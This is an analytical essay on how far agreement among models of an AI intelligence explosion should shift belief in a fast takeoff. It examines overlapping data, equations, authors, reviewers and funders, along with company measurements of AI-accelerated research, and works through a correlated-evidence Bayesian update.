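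Acknowledgements show that an author had contact with a reviewer, but not what the reviewer objected to or whether the author changed anything. Long author lists can also mislead. Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that many prominent people think an intelligence explosion deserves attention. It doesn't mean that 22 people estimated r separately, since the 17-month calculation takes its λ and β from Ho and Whitfill.

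### Who paid for it

Davidson's 2023 model is the clearest case of a funder shaping a takeoff model, because he built it while working for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient is also the largest documented donor to Epoch, whose data supply many of the models' inputs. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists nine Coefficient grants between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling about $47.8 million. All other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, including $600,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn in January 2025 and $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. Girish Sastry, who co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, gave $100,000 for robotics research.

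The dates of the grants matter when judging their influence. Epoch had received about $13.2 million from Coefficient by April 2024, and its researchers published their five estimates of r for software that year. The largest grant, $22.7 million, came in October 2026, after most of the takeoff models had come out.

Coefficient has endorsed Forethought, which published the 2025 papers, but there is no documented grant. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says that Coefficient and another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, were recommending it to donors. Forethought's leader explains in *Forethought has room for more funding* that it relies mostly on private donors. Good Ventures, a foundation that Coefficient advises, had decided that Forethought didn't fit its preferences. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* records a grant of £278,488 to a similarly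 named organization, but that money was for academic research on how to do the most good.

METR, whose time horizons are used in several forecasts, got its first large institutional funding from a group of donors that the Audacious Project brought together. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $17 million. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, Longview's pooled funds and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also support Epoch.

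These records don't show who funds the AI Futures Project or GovAI, so it's still unclear whether either shares a funder with the other groups.

People other than donors may also have an interest in the results. Epoch has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and it invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. METR depends on AI companies for free access to their models. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes gives this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. She also wrote that METR was open to limited donations from individual employees of those companies, but METR rules them out on its funding page.

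### How the overlap could bias results

Even models that share no data can give a biased picture if people with one view are more likely to build them. Suppose 20 teams consider building a takeoff model, and half of them expect an explosion. Eight of those ten teams build their model, but only two of the other ten do. If each model returns what its makers expected, eight of the ten published models will predict an explosion, although the teams were evenly split. Comparing the models' code and data wouldn't reveal this bias.

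The percentages that real models produce depend heavily on input ranges their makers chose, although the models don't simply return their makers' expectations. Some researchers also have more incentive than others to build these models. Forethought's *Donate* page describes the organization's purpose as research on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Strong evidence that no such transition was coming would undercut much of that agenda, but would give an economist studying ordinary growth little reason to change topic.

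Funders can have a similar effect by deciding which questions get studied. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million for Longview. A researcher whose topic doesn't interest Coefficient has few alternatives of that size. But about 93% of Coefficient's grant money to Epoch AI was general support, so Coefficient didn't pick most of Epoch's topics through its grants. Epoch also considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a partner.

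Reviewers could introduce a bias even if every correction they make is right, because people tend to check a result more carefully when it surprises them. A draft might have two errors that make takeoff look too fast and two that make it look too slow. Reviewers who expect a fast takeoff might find both errors that make it look too slow but only one that makes it look too fast. The corrected draft would have fewer errors but would lean towards a fast takeoff.

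Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far software can improve gives a small hint of this. One reviewer's suggestion led Davidson to add another source of gains, and a reader later found that the listed gains multiplied to more than he had stated. Both comments raised the total. But two cases prove very little, and Davidson kept the top of the range well below the corrected total.

Reviewers from the same circle can also raise objections. Chan and colleagues thank Wu, and present her work with Whitfill as evidence that a lack of compute could prevent an explosion. But a knowledgeable reviewer doesn't guarantee that a problem will be fixed. They also thank Ho, who could explain the estimates of r they borrowed, yet the published calculation still uses the oddly high λ of 1.40.

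When a shared reviewer removes errors, the models become both more accurate and less independent. Suppose the error in each of two estimates has a shared part and a separate part, each with a variance of 1. The errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the average of the estimates has an error variance of 1.5. A reviewer then catches enough separate mistakes to halve the variance of each separate part. The correlation rises to 0.67 and the effective number of models falls from 1.33 to 1.2, but the error variance of the average drops to 1.25. The pair is now better evidence, so a low effective number doesn't by itself mean that collaboration did harm.

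Publication is the last stage at which results can be selected. Readers don't see the models that researchers abandoned or the settings they tried and left out. The published results don't suggest that modelers always choose the most dramatic number. In one variant of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, AI's contribution builds up gradually before it takes over the research. This variant raises the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one from 17% to 32%, probably because its inputs are more aggressive. Davidson and Houlden published both figures but used the lower one as their headline result. Tadepalli published a result close to even odds, and the AI Futures forecasters replaced their best-known takeoff model with one that predicts a slower takeoff at median settings.

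The same network also produced much of the sceptical work. Whitfill and Wu's result on frontier experiments and Trammell's argument about parallel research both came from people listed in the table. Epoch has published doubts about a software-only explosion, including an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Anyone who dismisses Epoch's estimates of r because of Coefficient's funding would have to dismiss this work too.

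You can't judge whether a calculation is correct from who paid for it. Anyone can rerun Davidson and Houlden's simulation and get about 57%. The funder matters more for what readers can't check, such as why a guess is 8 instead of 4, or which projects never got started.

### Which links matter most

The links differ in how easily one mistake can get into two results. The order below runs from the most direct to the least.

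| Shared link | How one mistake affects both models | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Both calculations use the wrong number | Epoch's measurements of progress in computer vision |
| Equation | Both calculations leave out the same effect, unless their settings compensate | Jones's growth equation |
| Author | One person makes the same mistaken choice twice | Davidson |
| Reviewer | One person persuades two authors to make it | Greenblatt |
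| Funder | One body selects or steers people who then make it | Coefficient Giving |

Data come first because an error in them can spread without anyone making a further mistake. If two modelers borrow a value of r that is 20% too high, both models start with that error, even if the modelers have never met.

A faulty equation also affects every model that uses it, and it can cause a larger error, since changing how compute enters the equation can lengthen a takeoff from months to decades. But modelers can partly compensate by adjusting the equation's inputs. For example, Davidson and Houlden lower r because compute for experiments stops growing, while Chan and colleagues use the same basic equation without that reduction. If you ranked the links by the size of the possible error instead of how directly it spreads, the equation might well come first.

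Shared authors come third because authors can change their methods. Davidson is a named author of both those calculations, which treat r differently. He is one of 22 authors on the paper by Chan and colleagues, so he may have had little say over its calculation.

A shared author matters more when an input is a guess, because the author is then the source of the data. For example, Davidson and Houlden's guess at the initial speed-up from AI nearly reproduces their headline percentages by itself. If the same person supplied such a guess for two models, the models would be as closely linked as if they shared a dataset.

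A reviewer has less control over a model than an author does. Suppose Greenblatt's estimate of some input is 20% too high and two authors would otherwise have got it right. If each moves a quarter of the way towards his estimate on a logarithmic scale, their estimates end up about 5% too high. Authors may also ignore a reviewer, but they can't ignore a number they have put into their code.

Funders rank last because they affect a model's inputs only indirectly, through the choice of people or topics. Coefficient is also such a large donor that sharing it as a funder is weak evidence of a link between two particular papers, just as two economists may both have government grants and still disagree about inflation. A funder would rank much higher if it chose the assumptions or could block publication. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson in 2023, which gave it more scope for influence than an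 ordinary grant would have, but that isn't evidence that it interfered.

By this ranking, the calculations by Davidson and Houlden, Chan and colleagues, and Tadepalli form a cluster. All three use the same basic growth equation and draw on measurements of progress in computer vision, in addition to having personal links. The AI Futures Model is less closely related to them. Its feedback loop runs mainly through research taste, and its estimate of how fast taste improves doesn't come from the vision data. Like Tadepalli, it uses METR's time horizons, but mainly to date the start of takeoff.

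### The sceptics' shared sources

The sceptics' work overlaps in the same ways. Whitfill co-wrote three of the papers that treat compute as a possible limit on an explosion, and Wu co-wrote two. The two from 2025 both rely on figures for OpenAI's spending. If those figures misstate how much of the research budget goes to compute, both papers could be wrong for the same reason. They ask different questions, but they shouldn't count as two independent findings that compute will hold back progress.

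Economists who expect bottlenecks also borrow from one another. Many of their arguments rely on low elasticities of substitution taken from the wider economy. If AI researchers can work around a shortage of compute more easily than factories can work around a shortage of machines, those arguments will all be too pessimistic.

Charles Jones is at least as central to this side as Davidson is to the other. His work includes the growth equation, the 2020 study of research productivity, the "weak links" paper with Tonetti, and the 2019 model of task automation with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, which Tadepalli adapted. Both sides therefore depend on his work, and they disagree mostly about which numbers to put into his models and what to add to them.

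People who share data don't have to agree, either. Erdil co-wrote the study that gave Davidson and Houlden their starting value for r, yet he also wrote the sceptical essay with Barnett. His disagreement is good evidence that the data are compatible with both views, but it isn't a second measurement of r.

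## Evidence that does not pass through the models

The modelers and their critics draw on the same small set of data, so evidence from other sources is especially valuable. AI companies have started to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research. These measurements don't depend on r or on Jones's equation, but they are mostly self-reported, and the companies decide what to measure and what to release.

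### Measurements inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude carries out. The share that Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe work in this category as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of tasks, but the futurist Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic's chart shows no tasks that Claude completed entirely on its own.

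The share of the work Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. Under the formula behind Kwa's simpler model, doing 26% of the work almost instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because someone has to check the results. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

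Anthropic also estimates the pace of progress directly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the company's September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace, where the doubling is plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks the company already has.

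Cotra relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose estimate led the AI Futures group to move its dates in November. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

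The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). If the unreleased models are excluded, thezvi concedes, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

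Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

Even so, METR's assessment is the most independent evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. It isn't completely separate from the takeoff models, since METR also supplies the time horizons used in several forecasts, and the benchmark index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. But the result doesn't seem to reflect what people in this circle already believed. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed several of the takeoff models,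 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

This independence won't last if modelers fit their next models to METR's estimate. Those models would then agree with it by construction.

#### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measures activity. By mid-August, the company's research organization was running 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday, and experiments per researcher were at a record high. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably hasn't sped up as much as these figures have risen, and that its compute has also grown.

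Converting the 3.1 into a speed-up requires a model. If an hour of agent time contributed as much as an hour of a researcher's time, OpenAI's research workforce would effectively be 4.1 times as large. Davidson and Houlden use an exponent to represent diminishing returns to parallel labour, and their median value of 0.3 implies that progress would be 4.1^0.3, or about 1.5, times as fast. But that exponent is one of the guesses that outside evidence is supposed to check.

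Naam uses the same report to argue that AI is much less autonomous than benchmarks suggest. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. He estimates that their success rate falls to 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that July was no better than the average for the year so far. By METR's measure, Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. Naam extrapolates that GPT-5.6 Sol would do so on tasks of about four hours, 16 times the length he estimates from OpenAI's own work.

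Part of this gap arises because the two measures count different things. A researcher may step in on a task that the AI would have finished anyway, either to save time or because the goal has changed. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the year went on, which could keep the success rate flat while the agents improved. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose within several groups of tasks of similar length.

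Naam is still right that real research is messier than the benchmarks. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate from METR's tasks, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Progress that has sped up won't necessarily keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two with a *reproduction number*, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

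*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to estimate the present strength of the loop. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

- **The return to research.** A 1% increase in total research effort, including compute, makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
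- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence on it.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. With the first two values, that requires each point on the index to add about 15% to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

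The paper roughly estimates the third quantity by comparing two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Sixteen points later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, well below 15%.

At 9%, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. A 1% improvement from outside the loop leads to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI can therefore more than double the effect of an improvement even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. The doubled pace that METR found is compatible with a loop this weak or a stronger one.

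The 9% could be too high, because staff very likely overestimated their gain. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 2 times as of March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew of past gaps between perceived and actual gains. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which in this formula would mean a productivity gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times so far.

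The 9% could also be out of date. If the first eight points raised productivity 1.3-fold and the next eight raised it 3.1-fold, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be 14%, close to the threshold. The paper says there is ample evidence that the gains per point have been rising. In informal polls, Anthropic staff recently put their productivity at 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, those answers would put the gain per point above the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

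#### What the estimate shares with the takeoff models

Most of this calculation uses familiar data. Its growth rates for staff and chips come largely from Epoch AI, as does the link between efficiency and capability. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, which gives a return of 1. Ho and Whitfill got 0.96 from nearly the same growth rates. Only the productivity figure comes from a clearly different source, a survey of one company's employees.

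The conclusion also depends on which published figures you choose. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of software improvement are counted. Changing this figure alone would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

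The loop could also sustain itself for a while and then stall, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. Training then takes 50.5% of the original compute, so efficiency has almost doubled, but improving the same process further would save almost nothing. AI probably helps most with work whose results are easy to check. Anthropic's benchmarks cover the same sort of work, so a temporary spurt and the start of an explosion could look alike in its data.

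Evidence on research spending comes from outside the takeoff group. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. The takeoff models already allow for this rise in cost, so the finding doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

### Survey evidence

Surveys can collect the views of people who have never built a takeoff model, but they are evidence about takeoff speed only if their questions are about speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%, but that is a forecast of a date rather than of how fast takeoff would be.

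METR came closer in a pilot study published in August 2025. It asked AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Davidson and Houlden give a 57% chance to a similar speedup after full automation, with three years of AI progress happening in one.

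The lower survey figures don't contradict that 57%, because the question had a deadline. Suppose a respondent accepts the 57% and thinks growth can triple only if AI fully automates the research. She should answer 20% if she thinks automation has a 35% chance of happening early enough, and 8% if she thinks the chance is 14%. Someone who expects automation sooner but a slower takeoff could give the same answers.

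A better question would be, "If AI becomes able to do all AI research, how many years of progress at today's pace will happen in the following 12 months?" The answers could be compared directly with Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

Even good survey answers might not be independent of the models. *AI 2027* came out four months before METR published its results, and experts were probably more likely than superforecasters to have read it. That could explain some of the difference between the groups, but the experts may also have known more about AI. Surveyors could ask respondents which takeoff forecasts they had read.

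### Experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now be more useful than further statistics on past progress. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much software progress they make. This would measure how much a shortage of compute holds back research, which modelers now infer from company budgets or the wider economy.

Restricting compute can imitate a huge AI workforce at a fraction of the cost. In the formula that Davidson used for labour and compute, a team with a hundredth of its usual compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as a team with 100 times the staff. With equal weights on the two inputs, its progress would fall to:

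- 10% of the usual pace if the elasticity of substitution is 1;
- 6% at 0.83;
- 4% at 0.71;
- 1% at 0, when labour can't replace compute at all.

If the cut were only tenfold, the first three figures would be 32%, 28% and 24%. These would be hard to tell apart because some teams get lucky, so the experiment needs either severe restrictions or many teams.

The evidence would also have to show whether discoveries from experiments that use little compute still work in the largest models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few organizations could afford to test this at full scale. They also want experiments on how much software progress comes from better training data, since an AI workforce may not be able to supply that data.

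Another useful test would compare the same researchers working with and without AI. According to The Decoder, METR says this would be extremely informative but hard to organize. Repeating the comparison with each new model would measure what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* had to infer from staff surveys.

| Experiment | Result that would favour a fast takeoff | Result that would count against one |
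| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen compute budgets | Progress falls much less than compute does | Progress falls almost in proportion to compute |
| Trying small-scale discoveries in larger models | Most of the gains carry over | Researchers need large experiments to find what works |
| Separating the effects of data and algorithms | Most gains come from algorithms, or from data that AI can produce | Most gains come from data that people must supply |
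| The same researchers with and without AI | Each point of capability adds more to research than the last | The gains per point level off |

Companies could also provide evidence without running experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. It also calls for companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardized reports, because voluntary ones are incomplete and cover different things.

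Safety pauses are hard to use as natural experiments, as OpenAI's experience shows. In August, new security rules cut the computing allocated to training its Astra class of models by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so total compute barely changed. An earlier restriction in July did reduce total training, but it also forced researchers to rebuild their working methods. Slower progress in those weeks could have come from either the reduced training or the disruption.

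A randomized experiment would avoid that problem, and no takeoff model would already have used its data. But a takeoff could increase labour relative to compute 100,000-fold, and a test of a 100-fold increase can't show whether the elasticity would stay the same at that scale.

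## Working out how far the agreement should move you

The sum itself is short. Write down your odds on the claim before looking at the models, then multiply them by a likelihood ratio raised to the power m, where m is the effective number of models:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^m

Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio or the error correlation that determines m. The values used here for both, and for the starting odds, are illustrative. Readers who disagree with a value can substitute their own.

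### Stating the claim

"Takeoff will be fast" is too vague to assign a probability to. A more precise version is that AI reaches superintelligence, as the AI Futures group defines it, within two years of being able to do all the research at a leading AI company, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The two years start when that research is fully automated, so forecasts of when this will happen don't bear directly on the claim.

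The endpoint should be a finite level of ability, not a "singularity". Ord shows that the singularity depends on the form of the equation. In the standard equation, any faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time. If software quality A instead grows at a rate of A log A, growth is still faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date. With suitable constants, the pace rises tenfold in the same time on both curves. A claim about progress over two years can therefore hold under both equations, even though only the standard one reaches infinity.

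### Grouping the models

Someone who counts everything that looks like a model of a fast takeoff can easily get to eight:

- Davidson's 2023 model
- GATE
- *AI 2027*
- the AI Futures Model
- METR's simpler version of the AI Futures Model
- the calculations by Davidson and Houlden, Chan and colleagues and Tadepalli

Half of these don't count, because Davidson's 2023 model, GATE and METR's model don't provide a forecast for the period after full automation, and the *AI 2027* team has replaced its forecast. The inputs to METR's model also aren't new. Thomas Kwa, who built it in about 15 hours, describes them as basically educated guesses from other timelines models and from asking around.

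| Calculation | Where its returns to research come from | Equation | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and Houlden | Epoch's estimate for computer vision, adjusted | Jones's, with fixed compute | Davidson is an author |
| Chan and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill's estimates, including one for vision | Jones's | Davidson is one of 22 authors |
| Tadepalli | Four efficiency estimates, including one for vision, and staff growth | Jones's, with research split into tasks | Davidson commented |
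| AI Futures Model | Surveys on research taste, and a fit to past AI progress | Extended version of Jones's | A separate team |

The top three rows belong together, because they share an equation, some data and a person. The AI Futures Model is a looser relative.

These four calculations also give the precise claim less support than a count would suggest. Chan and colleagues' calculation supports it clearly, since progress becomes ten times as fast within 17 months and keeps accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's supports it weakly. By their rough conversion, superintelligence takes up to six years' worth of progress. Fitting that into two years requires the same average pace as fitting three years' worth into one, which happens in 57% of their runs. Tadepalli gets an acceleration in 49% of draws but doesn't calculate how long it takes. The AI Futures Model's published odds count time from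 the automated coder. Counting from full automation would raise them, perhaps to around even for superintelligence within two years.

### Choosing a correlation

Nobody can calculate ρ (the fraction of error variance that the models share) from past errors, but the published input ranges give some idea of its size.

Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff to get r. On a logarithmic scale, his range for efficiency accounts for about 85% of the variance in r, and his range for staff for the other 15%. If another modeler borrowed his efficiency figure but found a separate source for staff, the errors in their two values of r would correlate at about 0.85. If the modeler borrowed only the staff figure, the correlation would be about 0.15.

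A shared input matters only as much as it affects the results, and in his own simulation the staff figure has little effect. It appears in both of his conditions for an explosion, and slow staff growth makes both easier to meet. Yet both hold in 49% of draws, compared with the 48% expected if they were unrelated.

Most borrowing is partial. For example, Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate for computer vision, while an estimate for vision has only one sixth of the weight in Tadepalli's average. If the errors in his four sources are equally large and unrelated, and the vision estimates in the two papers have the same error, the correlation between the papers' efficiency figures is about 0.3.

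That counts only the copied data. All three calculations in the cluster also take r from years in which compute was growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues warn that this could make every such estimate too high. Errors of this kind are correlated even when nobody copies a number. I therefore think 0.3 is a reasonable lower limit for the cluster, and it is similar to Pennell and Reichler's 0.2 to 0.6 for climate models.

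A correlation near 1 would also be hard to defend, because the four calculations treat experiments, human tasks and research taste differently, and the AI Futures forecasters got a noticeably slower takeoff when they rebuilt their own model. A range of 0.3 to 0.8 seems fair, with 0.6 as a working value. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports that the combined answer is quite sensitive to dependence even in the simple case of normally distributed errors, so it's worth carrying the whole range through the calculation.

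### Doing the update

Eight models are equivalent to 2.6 independent models at a correlation of 0.3, 1.5 at 0.6 and 1.2 at 0.8, according to the formula m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

The likelihood ratio is harder to choose. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of predicting a fast takeoff if one will happen and a 30% chance if it won't, for a ratio of 2. If eight independent models all predicted a fast takeoff, they would multiply your odds by 2⁸, or 256, and take you from 50% to 99.6%. With an effective number of 1.5, they would multiply your odds by about 2.8 and take you to 74%.

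| Likelihood ratio of each model | Independent | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 81% | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 74% | 65% | 62% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 86% | 74% | 70% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 94% | 84% | 79% |

All of these figures are for someone who starts at even odds. At a ratio of 2 and a correlation of 0.6, someone who started at 10% would end at 24%, and someone who started at 80% would end at 92%.

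The number of models hardly matters once they overlap this much. Using the four models left after grouping instead of all eight lowers the result from 74% to 73%.

You can also set the correlations by group. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 between models in the cluster and 0.4 between each of them and the AI Futures Model. The average over the six pairs is 0.55, which gives 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.55), or about 1.5 again. If you prefer other values, you only need to change the average.

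#### Where the shortcut is exact

Raising the ratio to the power m is exact only if the models' scores are all the same and their errors are normally distributed, have the same variance and are equally correlated. If the scores differ but the other conditions hold, you can raise the geometric mean of the models' ratios to the power m instead.

That variation is useful here because the four calculations don't all support the claim equally. If Chan and colleagues get a ratio of 2, Davidson and Houlden get 1.5, and the other two get a neutral 1, the geometric mean is 1.32. Raising that to the power 1.5 moves even odds to about 60%, well below the 74% for models that all plainly predict a fast takeoff.

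People often reduce a model to a yes or a no, and then the correlation alone doesn't determine the answer. *Combining Overlapping Information* works through normal and yes-or-no cases and reports some surprising effects of dependence. One such effect is easy to reproduce. Take eight models that are each right two thirds of the time, which again makes the ratio 2, with an error correlation of 0.6. There are at least two ways to get that correlation:

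- There is a 60% chance that all eight copied one original and a 40% chance that they worked independently. If all eight then predict a fast takeoff, you should move from 50% to 67.5%, barely more than the 66.7% for one model. Unanimity is much more likely among copies, so it mostly shows that they copied.
- All eight have the same chance of being right on a given topic, but that chance varies from topic to topic (following a beta distribution). Eight matching answers then move you to 77%.

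The shortcut's 74% lies between the two. A precise figure such as 74.4% would be misleading even if someone had measured the correlation.

### When a model assumes part of the answer

A ratio of 2 is generous for models that begin with full automation. Starting there isn't a mistake, because the claim does too. But a model that treats the automation of research as a single completed step leaves out some of the main ways the claim could be false. For example, AI might pass every test of research ability but still need people to judge which results matter.

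Agreement among such models mostly supports the conditional they share, which holds only if nothing else gets in the way. The models would often predict a fast takeoff even if something else did. If each model has a 60% chance of predicting a fast takeoff when the claim is true and a 50% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2. Eight such models with a correlation of 0.6 then raise a 50% probability to only 57%.

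The table shows that this choice matters more than the correlation. At a ratio of 2, lowering the correlation from its highest value to its lowest raises the answer from 70% to 86%. At a correlation of 0.6, increasing the ratio from 1.2 to 3 raises it from 57% to 84%. So before arguing about how much two models overlap, it makes sense to ask how likely each would have been to predict a fast takeoff if takeoff were going to be slow.

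### The case for a larger update

The best reason to move further toward expecting a fast takeoff is that some results hold even when the model's structure changes. Tadepalli's model leaves out full automation and still produces an explosion in about half of its draws. Kwa's simplified AI Futures Model leaves out time horizons and doesn't let AI work substitute at all for the tasks left to humans. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research was still late 2032, and Kwa judged the original model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications".

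A model with a different structure can count against a rival explanation that another copy of the same model would leave untouched. Suppose you put 50% on the claim being true, 25% on the predictions being an artefact of assuming full automation, and 25% on all the models using too high a value of r. Another model with the same structure and data fits all three explanations equally well, so you stay at 50%. Then someone builds a model without full automation, and it also predicts a fast takeoff. If that result had a 20% chance under the artefact explanation and was certain under the other two, your confidence rises to 62.5%. If another team then measured r from unrelated data and got the same result, which had a 20% chance if the shared value was too high and was certain otherwise, you would reach 83%.

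The existing models support only a limited update, since Tadepalli's result still depends mostly on r and Kwa's is about when automation arrives. Both researchers changed the structure but kept much of the data. The models could support a much larger update if someone put new measurements of r and of the need for experiments into the existing equations.

### The case for a smaller update

The likelihood ratio should also allow for selection in which models people build and publish. Suppose that models predicting a slow takeoff are only a quarter as likely to get built and published as models predicting a fast one. Start again with a model that would predict a fast takeoff 60% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. Among published models, the figures become:

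- claim true: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × ¼) = 86%
- claim false: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × ¼) = 63%

The ratio falls from 2 to 1.36, so eight published models with a correlation of 0.6 move even odds to 62% instead of 74%. If the ratio had started at 1.2, they would move even odds to only 53%.

The quarter is a guess, and the real selection effect could be much weaker, since Tadepalli and the AI Futures forecasters have both published undramatic results.

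### Mistakes to avoid

The most common mistake is to count each paper as separate evidence. Davidson and colleagues' essay on when feedback loops accelerate is purely qualitative and based on mathematics that Halperin and Houlden had not yet published. Counting both the essay and the mathematics means counting the same argument twice. If that argument has a likelihood ratio of 2, the second count wrongly raises the odds from 2:1 to 4:1.

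A count of papers that agree can also leave out papers that don't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself, although it was getting stronger. The paper came from inside the network. Two of its nine authors were METR researchers, and METR gave it financial support. It measures the loop before full automation, so it doesn't directly contradict the two-year claim, but it does show that people in the network don't all report the same thing.

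Revisions cause a similar problem. The AI Futures Project has published a forecast, a model that replaced it and an update to that model. If you treated these as three independent predictions of a fast takeoff, each with a ratio of 2, you would go from 50% to 89%. Only the latest version should count, because the project no longer stands behind the others. With the same ratio, it would take you to 67%. The older versions still show how much the result moves when the same people change their assumptions, which should affect the ratio you give the latest one.

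Even eight perfect copies of a model provide one model's worth of evidence, so some readers go too far the other way when they ignore the models after learning how much they overlap. At a correlation of 1, the effective number of models is 1, and a likelihood ratio of 2 still moves you from 50% to 67%. Combining related models can also reduce the errors they don't share. RealClimate (2018) points out that the average of the climate models in a comparison generally performs better than any single model, even though the models may share errors.

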